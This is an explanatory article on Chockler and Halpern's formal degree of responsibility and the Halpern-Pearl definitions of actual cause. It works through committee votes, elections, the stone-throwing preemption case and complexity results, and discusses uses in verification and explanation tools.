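# Formal measures of degree of responsibility and blame, and how well they match people's judgments

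## Causal models and the trouble with "it would not have happened otherwise"

The degree of responsibility is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far an outcome depended on one person's action. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced it in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), along with the degree of blame, which also accounts for what the person believed before acting. Both are computer scientists, and one use they had in mind was checking computer programs, but most of their examples are about people, such as voters in an election, two rock throwers and a firing squad. Psychologists have since asked participants in experiments how responsible someone is, or how much to blame, and compared the answers with the formula. Researchers in both fields have also proposed rival measures.

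To use the formula, we must first say what makes one event a cause of another, and that question is much older than the formula. An example with a very small committee shows why the question is hard and how Chockler and Halpern's measure deals with it.

### A committee of two

Suppose a committee has two members, Ada and Ben, and one yes vote is enough to pass a policy. A *structural causal model* of the committee is a set of variables together with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. Let A be 1 if Ada votes yes and 0 if she votes no, let B do the same for Ben, and let P be 1 if the policy passes and 0 if it fails. Ada and Ben have their reasons for voting as they do. A modeller who has no interest in the reasons can fold them into two background variables, U₁ for whatever settles Ada's vote and U₂ for whatever settles Ben's. The equations are then:

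A = U₁

B = U₂

P = max(A, B)

The equation for P is the voting rule. P takes the larger of the two votes, so a single 1 is enough.

Variables such as U₁ and U₂, whose values come from outside the model, are *exogenous*. A, B and P are *endogenous*, because the equations determine their values. A *context* is one setting of the exogenous variables. It represents the background facts, which together with the equations determine what happens. In the context (1, 1), both members vote yes and the policy passes. In the context (1, 0), Ada votes yes and Ben votes no, and the policy still passes. The equations contain no loops, so each context has exactly one solution.

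Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, likens the equals sign in these equations to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side determines the left and never the reverse. This direction matters for an *intervention*, which sets a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving all the other equations alone. Setting Ada's vote to no, written [A ← 0], replaces A = U₁ with A = 0. Ben's equation does not mention Ada, so his vote keeps the value set by the context, and the voting rule then gives the new value of P. If the policy fails because a clerk loses the paperwork, the intervention is [P ← 0], and both votes stay as they were. If Ben habitually copied Ada, the model would need the equation B = A, and changing her vote would change his as well.

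Only endogenous variables can be causes or have causes, so the choice of variables limits the possible answers. The committee model has no variable for the chair who put the policy on the agenda, so in this model the chair caused nothing. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl accept this consequence. In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), they say that a claim about causes holds only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different answers. They count this as a merit, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. They also deny that it is circular to use causal equations to look for causes. The equations hold general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, whereas the question concerns one event, such as whether arson caused a particular fire.

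### The but-for test

The oldest idea of a cause that fits causal models comes from David Hume, who explained causation in 1748 with the words "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lawyers know the idea as the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Halpern calls it perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence. In *Bostock*, a 2020 US Supreme Court case about sex discrimination, Justice Gorsuch described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*).

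A causal model makes the but-for test exact. The event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ in a given context if X = x and φ both actually happened and, for some other value x′, the intervention [X ← x′] makes φ false (written ¬φ). An action that passes this test is *pivotal*, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the outcome. When Ada votes yes and Ben votes no, Ada's vote is pivotal, so the test gives the obvious answer that her vote was a cause.

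Now let both vote yes.

| Change made in the context (1, 1) | A | B | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada's vote set to no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's vote set to no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both votes set to no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither Ada's nor Ben's yes vote passes the but-for test, because the other vote would have been enough to pass the policy. The test therefore implies that neither vote caused the policy to pass. This is *overdetermination*, a case with more causes than the outcome needed. The verdict looks worse when compared with a stricter committee in which both votes are necessary, so that P = min(A, B). There, each yes vote is a but-for cause. When one vote is enough, neither is, even though Ada and Ben vote the same way in both cases.

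The but-for test classifies Ada's single vote as not a cause, and it doesn't measure what she contributed. Her vote and Ben's together do pass the test, as the bottom row of the table shows, but that result doesn't isolate her contribution. One could still accept that her vote was not a cause. Chockler and Halpern note that after a lopsided vote people do say that the cause is somewhat "diffuse".

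### Dependence under a contingency

The solution is to test whether the policy would depend on Ada's vote if Ben had voted no. It would, but because Ben actually voted yes, changing Ada's vote alone doesn't reveal this. A hypothetical change to other variables, made to test whether the outcome depends on a given action, is called a *contingency*. Andreas and Guenther (2022) describe testing for dependence under contingencies, actual or not, as the general strategy of the more sophisticated counterfactual accounts of causation.

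Contingencies need limits, or almost anything will turn out to be a cause. Halpern and Pearl's original definition sets these limits with three conditions, labelled AC for "actual cause". It comes from their 2001 conference paper, *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2013, cited by the year of its online copy). Chockler and Halpern built their measure on this version. Let M be the model and u the context, and read (M, u) ⊨ ψ as "ψ is true in M in the context u". X may be one variable or several. X = x is a cause of φ in (M, u) if these conditions hold:

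- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both actually happened.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z, and a choice of values x′ for X and w′ for W, such that both of these are true:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ. Under the contingency W = w′, changing X removes the outcome.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the actual values of the variables in Z′. Under the same contingency, leaving X as it was preserves the outcome, even if one also holds any of the other variables in Z at their actual values.
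- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Informally, Z holds the variables on the path from the cause to the outcome, and W holds everything off to the side.

To check Ada's vote, let X be A, with x = 1, and let φ be P = 1. AC1 holds because she voted yes and the policy passed. For AC2, let Z contain A and P, let W contain B, and let the contingency be B = 0. If Ben votes no, changing Ada's vote to no gives P = 0, so (a) holds. If Ben votes no and Ada votes yes, P = 1, and holding P at its actual value of 1 changes nothing, so (b) holds. AC3 holds because a single vote has no smaller part that could be the cause. Ada's vote is therefore a cause, and by the same steps so is Ben's.

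Without AC2(b), the definition could count irrelevant events as causes. Suppose Ada sneezed during the meeting, and add a variable S for the sneeze, with no influence on anything else. Let the contingency be that Ada and Ben both vote no. If Ada does not sneeze under this contingency, the policy fails, so the sneeze satisfies AC2(a), even though the two no votes alone made the policy fail. AC2(b) rules out the sneeze because it requires the policy to pass when the sneeze is restored and both votes stay at no, and the policy still fails.

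The sneeze could also be counted as part of a cause. "Ada voted yes and sneezed" satisfies AC1 and AC2, but AC3 excludes it because the vote alone satisfies both. Eiter and Lukasiewicz later proved, as Hopkins did independently, that every cause under this definition is a single event. The definition therefore reverses the verdicts of the but-for test. Ada's vote and Ben's vote are each a cause, but the pair, the only one of the three to pass the but-for test, is not.

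AC2(b) refers to subsets because a simpler requirement, that every variable in Z keep its actual value under the contingency, is too strict. Halpern and Pearl considered that requirement and rejected it with a voting example of this kind. Suppose a machine counts the yes votes, with T = A + B, and the policy passes if T is at least 1. Both members vote yes, so T is 2. Under the contingency that Ben votes no, T drops to 1, but the policy still passes. The simpler requirement would rule out this contingency because the count changed, and neither member would be a cause. AC2(b) allows the count to change as long as the outcome does not. It also requires the outcome to stay the same if the count is set back to 2, which it does. This second condition is needed for cases of *preemption*, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup cause can. Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005 because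 the original version could make loading a gun that nobody fired a cause of a death by another gun. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) went further and allowed only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values.

A fair objection is that Ben did vote yes, so it is unclear why a meeting in which he voted no should decide what Ada's vote did in this one. Halpern and Pearl argue that contingencies bring out a dependence that is really in the equations, and that their definition handles the examples that defeated earlier definitions, though they don't claim to prove it is the right one. This seems good enough for votes, since it is not far-fetched that a committee member could vote the other way.

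The definition gives a less plausible result in a case that Halpern discusses, due to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin has a change of heart and leaves the poison out of the victim's coffee, while a bodyguard puts in an antidote. The victim survives, since either the absence of poison or the presence of the antidote is enough. This is the same equation as the committee's, with the assassin's restraint and the antidote in place of the two yes votes. The definition therefore makes the antidote a cause of survival, even though there was no poison for it to work on, and most people would say it was not a cause. Halpern concludes that there must be more to causation than the equations, and adds information about which situations are normal. Any measure of responsibility computed from the equations alone has the same problem, because it must assign the bodyguard as much responsibility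 as it assigns Ada.

### Causal and moral responsibility

Calling someone a cause in this sense does not imply a moral judgment of them. Suppose Ada took a bribe, while Ben read the evidence and voted his conscience, or suppose someone had threatened Ben's family. The causal analysis is the same in every version because the votes and the voting rule are the same. This analysis covers only *causal responsibility*, whereas *moral responsibility* also depends on what people intended, what else they could have done, and whether they had a justification.

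Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and alternative actions "by design", but say that both seem necessary for moral questions. They take it as beyond question that Harry Truman was in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but say that judging whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible would require considering his alternatives and what they would have led to. In another example, a child pokes at a gun's trigger out of curiosity and the father dies. The child's act is a cause of the death and the degree of responsibility is 1, the maximum, yet few people would hold the child culpable. The degree of blame partly addresses this because it depends on what the child thought might happen, but Chockler and Halpern grant that capturing intention properly would also require a model of motives and preferences.

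This makes the formula harder to compare with human judgments, although it does not count against the formula as a measure of causal contribution. Chockler and Halpern observe that people often use "responsibility" and "blame" interchangeably. A participant who takes either word in a moral sense is answering a question that the formula does not address.

### Two votes to nil and ten to nil

Even for purely causal purposes, the definition so far gives only a yes or a no. If the committee has ten members, one yes vote is still enough, and all ten vote yes, then Ada's vote is still a cause. In the contingency where the other nine vote no, the policy depends on her vote alone, and AC2(b) holds as before. Her vote was also a cause of the 2–0 result, both when one yes vote was enough and in the strict committee, where the policy needed both votes. The definition cannot distinguish these cases,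 although it is natural to think that her share in the outcome is smaller when any one of nine other votes would have been enough.

The cases differ in the size of the contingency. Ada's vote is already pivotal in the strict committee. To make it pivotal in the 2–0 vote, one other person would have had to vote differently, and in the 10–0 vote nine would. Chockler and Halpern turn that count into a grade, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to other variables that makes the action pivotal. Ada's grade is therefore 1 in the strict committee, 1/2 in the 2–0 vote and 1/10 in the 10–0 vote. A probability that her vote was a cause would not capture this difference, because it would express doubt about the facts, and everyone knows how everyone voted and what the rule was.

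## An election won 11–0 or 6–5: counting the changes that would make a vote decisive

Chockler and Halpern introduce their measure with an election in which eleven people choose between two candidates, Mr. B and Mr. G. If Mr. B wins 6–5, any one of his six supporters could have changed the result by switching votes, but if he wins 11–0, no supporter could have done so alone. Every vote for Mr. B is a cause of his victory in both elections, but each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1 at 6–5 and only 1/6 at 11–0.

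### The definition, applied to the election

The formal definition builds on condition AC2, the part of the definition of cause that tests for dependence under a contingency. Chockler and Halpern write dr((M, u), (X = x), φ) for how responsible X = x is for the outcome φ in a model M and a context u. The value depends on whether X = x is a cause of φ:

- If it is not a cause, the degree of responsibility is 0.
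- If it is a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of variables in W whose values have to differ from their actual values for AC2 to hold.

A contingency may hold some variables at their actual values as well as changing others, but only the changes count towards k. The action itself is counted separately, as the 1 in the denominator, so k + 1 is the total number of variables that must change to prevent the outcome. An action that is already pivotal has k = 0 and degree 1. If no contingency makes the action pivotal, one can treat k as infinite, which gives degree 0.

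Let X₁ to X₁₁ be the votes, with 1 for Mr. B and 0 for Mr. G, and let O be 1 if Mr. B wins, which takes at least six votes. If he wins 6–5, changing any one of his votes makes him lose 5–6. No other vote has to change, so k = 0 and each of his supporters has degree of responsibility 1.

In Mr. B's 11–0 win, voter 1 would have been pivotal if five of the other ten had voted for Mr. G, making the result 6–5. With only four switches, Mr. B would lead 7–4 and would still win 6–5 if voter 1 switched too. With six, Mr. B would lose 5–6 even with voter 1's support, which AC2(b) rules out. So k = 5 and the degree is 1/6. If Mr. B had won 1001–0, 500 other voters would have had to switch, and each vote would have had degree 1/501.

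The five people who voted for Mr. G in the 6–5 election have degree of responsibility 0 for Mr. B's victory. One of their votes would be a cause only if, in some contingency, Mr. B would win if that person voted against him and lose if that person voted for him. This can't happen under majority rule, because an extra vote never hurts the candidate who gets it.

### A rule for any threshold

The same reasoning gives a formula for any vote with a fixed threshold. Suppose a policy needs T yes votes and gets S. A voter is pivotal exactly when T − 1 of the other voters vote yes, because the policy then passes with that voter's yes and fails without it. To find k, we count how many of the others would have to switch to reach T − 1.

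If the policy passes, a yes voter has S − 1 other yes voters alongside. The number that would have to switch to no is (S − 1) − (T − 1) = S − T, so

each yes voter's degree of responsibility for the policy passing = 1/(S − T + 1).

If the policy fails, a no voter faces S yes votes from the others. The number that would have to switch from no to yes is T − 1 − S, so

each no voter's degree of responsibility for the policy failing = 1/(T − S).

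Voters on the losing side have degree 0 in both cases, for the reason given above.

Suppose a policy needs six yes votes from a board of nine. If eight members vote yes, the policy passes with two votes to spare, and each yes voter has degree of responsibility 1/(8 − 6 + 1) = 1/3. If only two vote yes, the policy fails, and each of the seven no voters has degree 1/(6 − 2) = 1/4. In the second case, three other no voters would have to switch to bring the total to five yes votes before one more voter's switch could pass the policy.

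Both formulas give degree 1 for the narrowest result. They look different only because the narrowest pass has S = T and the narrowest failure has S = T − 1.

For the eleven-person election, where T = 6, the formula gives these values for Mr. B's supporters:

| Result | Degree of each supporter | Sum over all supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8–3 | 1/3 | about 2.67 |
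| 9–2 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10–1 | 1/5 | 2 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | about 1.83 |

The first surplus vote halves every supporter's degree of responsibility, while the fifth lowers it only from 1/5 to 1/6. Psychologists later used committee votes to test whether people's judgments follow this pattern.

These numbers are the same under different versions of the definition of cause, but the calculation changes. Halpern's 2015 definition allows only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values, so we can't imagine five other voters switching. At 11–0, no single vote is then a cause. Any six votes together are a cause, because changing all six defeats Mr. B and changing only five doesn't. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) gives a matching definition of the degree of responsibility as 1/k, where k is the number of variables in the smallest cause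 that includes the action, plus the number of variables that the test has to hold fixed. In the 11–0 election, the test doesn't have to hold any variables fixed, so k = 6 and the degree is again 1/6.

### Neither a probability nor a share

The 1/6 measures how far the actual result was from one in which voter 1's vote would have been decisive. It is neither a share of the credit nor the chance that voter 1's vote decided the election, which is zero after an 11–0 count.

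The degrees can't be read as shares of the victory, since shares would add up to 1 and the sums in the last column of the table do not. The sum is S/(S − T + 1), which equals 1 only when a single yes vote is enough to win. When every yes vote is necessary, each yes voter has degree 1 and the sum is S. Suppose Mr. B's victory did some damage and a court charged each of his supporters the total cost times that supporter's degree. It would collect six times the cost at 6–5 and nearly twice the cost at 11–0. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the measure in a system for auditing accidents among AI agents and robots, and they warn that the degrees "need not sum to one" and are not shares of the outcome. Two commands that would each have caused an accident alone get 1/2 each, three such commands get 1/3 each, and two commands that were both necessary get 1 each.

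The measure also depends only on the fewest votes that would have to change to make a voter pivotal, not on how many ways there are to choose those votes. At 11–0, there are 252 ways to choose the five other voters whose switching would make voter 1 pivotal. In a committee of six where one yes vote is enough and all six vote yes, a member is pivotal only if all five others vote no, so there is only one way. The degree is 1/6 in both cases. It also doesn't depend on whether the five others were wavering or firmly decided.

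Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) object to this feature in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*. They assign responsibility to the states of a computer system that has failed. For each state, they consider groups of other states that cannot prevent the failure by themselves but can once that state joins them. A measure based on the smallest such group ranks a state with a single group of three above a state with hundreds of groups of four, because the first scores 1/4 and the second 1/5. That ranking is hard to defend as a measure of a state's overall influence, but the smallest group is the right thing to look for if the aim is to find how few changes would make the outcome depend on that state. The number of larger groups is irrelevant to that aim.

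Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". It would have been more accurate, since the formula measures how close an action came to being critical. But it would also have caused confusion, because psychologists have since used "criticality" for how much a group's success depends on a member before anyone has acted. Chockler and Halpern also raise some of the problem cases themselves, such as a voter in a 100–99 win who has the same degree 1 as the only voter in a 1–0 win.

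### Why the number is hard to compute

In an election, we can find k, the smallest number of changes that would make a vote decisive, by subtraction because voters are interchangeable. In the 11–0 election, switching any five of the other ten votes is enough. In most models it matters which variables change, and finding the smallest set can be very hard.

Suppose a dinner takes place only if the host agrees and all the guests know each other. Ten people have accepted, several of them strangers to each other, and the host refuses, so the dinner doesn't happen. The host's refusal would become pivotal if enough guests dropped out that the rest all knew each other. The smallest number who would have to drop out, k, is ten minus the size of the largest group of mutual acquaintances. If that group has four people, k = 6 and the refusal's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1) = 1/7.

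Computer scientists call such a group a clique. Finding the largest one in a network is a standard hard problem, and no known method is fast for every large network. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman, in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, turn any network into a causal model of this kind, so a fast way to compute degrees of responsibility would also be a fast way to find the largest clique.

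To measure exactly how hard the problem is, they break the search for k into yes-or-no questions of the form "Could at most this many changes make the action pivotal?" In the dinner example, someone who answers yes can prove it by naming the guests who would have to drop out, and anyone can check the list quickly. Questions whose yes answers have short, quickly checkable proofs make up the class NP. Finding such a proof may still take a very long time.

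A few such questions are enough to pin down k. If four changes would do, then five or more would also do under the "at most" wording, so the answers switch from no to yes exactly once as the number rises. One can therefore start in the middle and halve the range each time, as one looks up a name in a phone book. For the host's refusal, k is somewhere from 0 to 9:

1. Are four changes enough? No, so k is between 5 and 9.
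2. Are seven enough? Yes, so k is 5, 6 or 7.
3. Are five enough? No, so k is 6 or 7.
4. Are six enough? Yes, so k = 6.

With a thousand possible values, ten questions are enough, and doubling the range adds only one more. This is binary search, so the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. When every variable has only two possible values, computing the degree of responsibility is complete for the class FP^NP[log n]. FP means that the task is to compute a value in polynomial time, or within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size n. NP[log n] means that the computation may ask about log n questions from NP, counting each answer as a single step. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. In practice, answering each question may take a very long search.

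When variables can take more than two values, even checking a proposed contingency can be hard. AC2(b) has to hold for every subset of the variables in Z, and thirty variables have more than a billion subsets. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that a single check is enough in two-valued models. No such shortcut is known for general models, so each question in the binary search has the form "Is there a contingency such that, for every subset, the outcome survives?" Questions of this form belong to Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. The same binary search with these harder questions computes the degree, and Chockler and Halpern proved that this problem is complete for FP^Σ₂ᴾ[log n] in general models.

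These results hold for the original 2001 definition of cause. The 2005 revision also requires that the outcome still occur when only some of the changes in the contingency are made. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved that the shortcut no longer works under the revised definition, and that two-valued models are then as computationally hard as general ones.

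The measure is still usable, because typical cases are easier than the worst case. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman point out that it is often enough to know whether a degree is at least 1/2 or 1/3. With a thousand variables, testing for 1/3 means trying every set of at most two other variables, about half a million sets, which a computer can do easily. They also give a method for two-valued formulas in which each variable appears once, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the formula.

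Alechina and colleagues found another easy case in plans that a team carries out together, such as a highway upgrade in which one crew lays cables before another surfaces the road. If there is only one way to meet each task's requirements, a computer can find every degree of responsibility in polynomial time. If there are alternatives, the problem becomes NP-complete. Alternatives make responsibility both interesting and hard to compute because an action can matter without being necessary.

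### Redundant states in computer programs

Chockler and Halpern had a use for the measure in *model checking*, where their main concern was backups. In model checking, an engineer describes a program or circuit as a set of states with transitions between them, writes a specification, and uses a tool to check whether the system satisfies it. If the system fails, the tool usually shows an example of the failure. If it passes, most tools stop there, but the result can be misleading because the specification may be too weak to catch a real fault.

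Engineers therefore ask which parts of the system the "yes" answer depends on. A state is *covered* if changing a given fact in that state would make the system violate the specification. This is the but-for test again, and it has the usual trouble with overdetermination. Suppose the specification requires a request to be followed eventually by a grant, and the system issues grants in three successive states. Removing any one grant leaves two, so none of the three states is covered, just as if the grants were irrelevant.

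The degree of responsibility gives more information than coverage. A specification of the form "eventually p" holds if p is true in at least one state along the way. If p is true in exactly one state, that state has degree 1. If p is true in three, two would have to change before the third became decisive, so k = 2 and each has degree 1/3. With a hundred such states, each would have degree 1/100, but under coverage each state would be "not covered" whether there were three or a hundred.

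How an engineer should respond to a low degree depends on why the extra states are there. The system may have needed to issue three grants, in which case the specification should have demanded them. Two of the grants may serve no purpose, in which case the design could be simpler. Or the repetition may be deliberate, so that the system keeps working when something breaks. A degree of 1/3 in this example means that the specification still holds if any two of the three states fail, whereas a state with degree 1 is a single point of failure. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman suggest that a designer who wants fault tolerance could require every state to have a degree of at most 1/3, so that each has at least two backups. A degree of 1/100 may mean that the design has more backups than it needs.

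This seems to me a more comfortable home for the formula than elections.

 The engineer wants to know how many things can break before one more failure is fatal, and that is exactly what k counts.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes industrial tools that use parts of the idea. IBM's RuleBase platform marks the causes of a failure with red dots on the record of the failed run, without giving degrees of responsibility. A circuit-checking tool at Intel used approximate degrees to decide which parts of a circuit to examine in detail first, and it did better than engineers who chose by hand. According to Chockler, computing every degree exactly is feasible only for very small systems, but looking only for causes above some threshold is manageable.

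Later uses outside verification also rely heavily on approximation. *ReX*, a tool that explains why an image classifier gave its answer, covers up parts of the picture and ranks the pixels by approximate responsibility. An exact ranking is intractable even for this special case, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) applies ReX to medical images. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which deals with machines under software control, estimates degrees of responsibility by sampling random events. Database researchers use the same fraction to measure how much a single record contributes to the answer to a query, as *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management* (2025) describes. In verification itself, Baier and colleagues replace the smallest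 set with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that takes every group into account.

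## Two stones and one bottle: how the choice of model changes the number

When an engineer checks a program, the program supplies the causal model. For everyday events, someone has to choose the variables and their possible values, and the degree of responsibility can change with that choice. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his stone would have shattered the bottle if hers had not.

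This is a case of preemption. The but-for test implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle would have shattered without it. Intuitively, her throw was the cause and Billy's was not.

### Three answers for Suzy

The simplest model has a variable for each throw, ST and BT, and one for whether the bottle shatters, BS. Its equation, BS = max(ST, BT), is the same as the two-member committee's. Suzy's throw becomes pivotal if Billy doesn't throw, so k = 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is Billy's by the same reasoning. The model doesn't represent whose stone arrived first, so it would describe two simultaneous hits equally well.

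Chockler and Halpern therefore add two variables, SH for "Suzy's stone hits" and BH for "Billy's stone hits":

SH = ST

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0

BS = max(SH, BH)

When both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To test Suzy's throw, we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then neither stone hits, and the bottle survives. Holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change, so k = 0 and Suzy's degree is 1.

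The obvious way to make Billy's throw pivotal is to suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, but this contingency fails AC2(b):

1. If neither of them throws, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds.
2. If Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, BH becomes 1 and the bottle shatters, as AC2(b) requires.
3. AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter when we reset any variables on the path from Billy's throw to their actual values. BH is on that path, and its actual value is 0. With BH back at 0 and Suzy not throwing, the bottle survives, so AC2(b) fails.

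No other contingency works either. BH must be on the path, because Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through it. Once BH is back at 0, the bottle shatters only if SH = 1. But Billy's throw doesn't affect SH, so the bottle would then shatter even if he didn't throw. His throw is therefore not a cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0.

Halpern concludes that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value depends on which of the two events was the cause, or it can't show which one it was. Lawyers rely on the same kind of difference when they argue that the fatal bullet entered from the left, where one suspect stood, and not from the right. A modeller could instead give BS three values, for "intact", "shattered by Suzy's stone" and "shattered by Billy's stone", but Halpern says this "borders on cheating" because it almost builds the answer into the model.

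Suzy's degree of 1 depends on an odd scenario, in which she doesn't throw and Billy, who never misses, throws and misses. Chockler and Halpern let the modeller specify which settings are *allowable*. If this one is not, the smallest change that makes Suzy's throw pivotal is for Billy not to throw, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2 again. Billy's degree stays at 0. They think this result captures a significant intuition, presumably that Suzy mattered less because Billy's stone was on its way. (Later in the paper they give her degree as "0 or 1/2", which must be a slip for 1 or 1/2.)

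### Votes that come in blocks

The degree of responsibility also depends on the range of values a variable can take. Halpern considers an election with two voters, one controlling eight votes and the other three. Both back Mr. B, who wins 11–0.

If nobody can split a block, the first voter is pivotal and has degree 1. The second has degree 0, because the first voter's eight votes settle the result whichever way they go. Suppose instead that the rules allow splitting, so that the first voter's variable can take any value from 0 to 8. If the first voter had split the block 4–4, the second would have decided the election. That changes only one variable, so the second voter's degree is now 1/2, although both voters voted the same way as before.

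This 1/2 doesn't depend on the size of the blocks. It would be the same if the first voter had 1,000 votes and the second had one, because splitting the first voter's votes 500–500 still changes only one variable. But if we represent the eight votes by eight separate variables, three of them have to change before the second voter's block is decisive, so the second voter's degree is 1/4.

Halpern suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make a voter critical. The first voter could have given Mr. B any number of votes from 0 to 7 instead of 8, and the second voter is critical if that number is 3, 4 or 5, which gives 3/8. This method uses more of the model, but its result also depends more heavily on the list of possible values.

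In this example the electoral rules determine whether a block can be split, but other cases have no such rules. Halpern describes a river where 80 kilograms of pollutant is enough to kill the fish. One company dumps 100 kilograms and another dumps 60. Under the original definition of cause, the smaller polluter is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. If the larger one could only have dumped 0 or 100, the smaller one's degree of responsibility is 0. Halpern asks whether the verdict on one company should depend on what the other could have dumped, and leaves the question open.

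### Three versions of the definition

The definition of cause used so far is the original one from 2001. Halpern and Pearl revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015, both times changing only AC2.

| Version | Values a contingency may use | What must hold when the action is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | The outcome occurs, even with any variables on the path reset to their actual values |
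| Updated (2005) | Any | The same, even if we make only some of the changes in the contingency |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | No separate condition, since nothing else has changed |

The 2005 update was a response to an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because it would have been decisive if B had shot and C had not. That takes two changes, so A has degree 1/3, even though the gun A loaded was never fired. The updated definition also requires the prisoner to die if we make only one of the two changes. If we change only C's action, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's degree falls to 0.

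The modified definition gives A a degree of responsibility of 0 more directly, because it rules out supposing that B shoots. It is also simple to apply to the bottle. Suzy's throw is a cause because we can hold BH at 0, but Billy's is not, because Suzy's stone hits whatever he does.

The drawback is that no single action is a cause in cases of overdetermination, such as the 11–0 election, where each vote is only *part of a cause* made up of six votes. Halpern says that parts of causes often correspond to what we call causes in ordinary language, and *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) follows his suggestion and counts each part as a cause. Halpern also proved that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones.

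The matching formula from Alechina, Halpern and Logan adds the number of events in the cause to the number of variables that the test holds fixed, and divides 1 by the smallest such total. At 11–0, the formula still gives each voter 1/6, because the five votes that used to be in the contingency are now in the cause. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) uses this measure as a baseline for teams of agents that act in sequence.

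The two formulas give different results when the test has to hold a variable fixed. Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, but the test holds BH at 0, so the total is 2 and her degree is 1/2 rather than 1. Chockler's 2016 restatement of the original formula also gives 1/2, because it takes k to be the size of the smallest contingency rather than the number of changed values in it.

For some elections the modified definition is a clear improvement. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood considers a candidate, A, who beats B by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier definitions, all 17 of A's voters are causes of the victory, and B's two voters are not. But if there is also a third candidate, C, who gets no votes, those definitions make voting for B a cause of A's victory, with degree 1/9. This is because if eight of A's voters had chosen C, A would have had nine votes and C eight, and a B voter who switched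 to C would have produced a 9–9 tie. Someone who voted for A has degree 1/8, which is hardly more. The modified definition doesn't allow the eight imaginary switches. Any eight of A's voters together are a cause, so each has degree 1/8, and B's voters have degree 0 whether or not C is on the ballot.

It does less well on a puzzle from Clark Glymour and colleagues. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire, under these rules:

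- If voters 1 and 2 agree, their choice wins.
- If voters 2 to 5 all agree and voter 1 disagrees, voter 1's choice wins.
- Otherwise the majority wins.

Voters 1 and 2 choose the round-up, the other three choose the campfire, and the round-up wins. Voter 1 is pivotal because the campfire would win by a majority of four to one if voter 1 switched. If voter 2 switched, voter 1 would be alone against the other four, but voter 1's choice, the round-up, would still win, so voter 2 is not pivotal. Under the earlier definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the three against it.

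Under the modified definition, only voter 1's vote is a cause by itself, but the other votes are parts of causes. If voter 2 and any one campfire voter had both switched, the campfire would have won, so each such pair is a cause. Voters 2 to 5 therefore all have degree 1/2, as they did under the original measure. This makes each voter who opposed the round-up as responsible for it as voter 2, who supported it.

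Halpern's intuition is that votes 1 and 2 are the causes. He gets this result by adding variables for which of the three rules applied and what it recommended. These variables serve the same purpose as the "hits" variables in the bottle example. We can now hold fixed the fact that the second rule did not apply, which makes voter 2's vote a cause by itself. Under the modified measure, voter 2's degree stays at 1/2, while the three campfire voters drop to 0.

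Researchers have continued to propose definitions since the modified one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes twelve more, compares them mostly on Halpern and Pearl's examples, and recommends one of them.

### Ranking contingencies by normality

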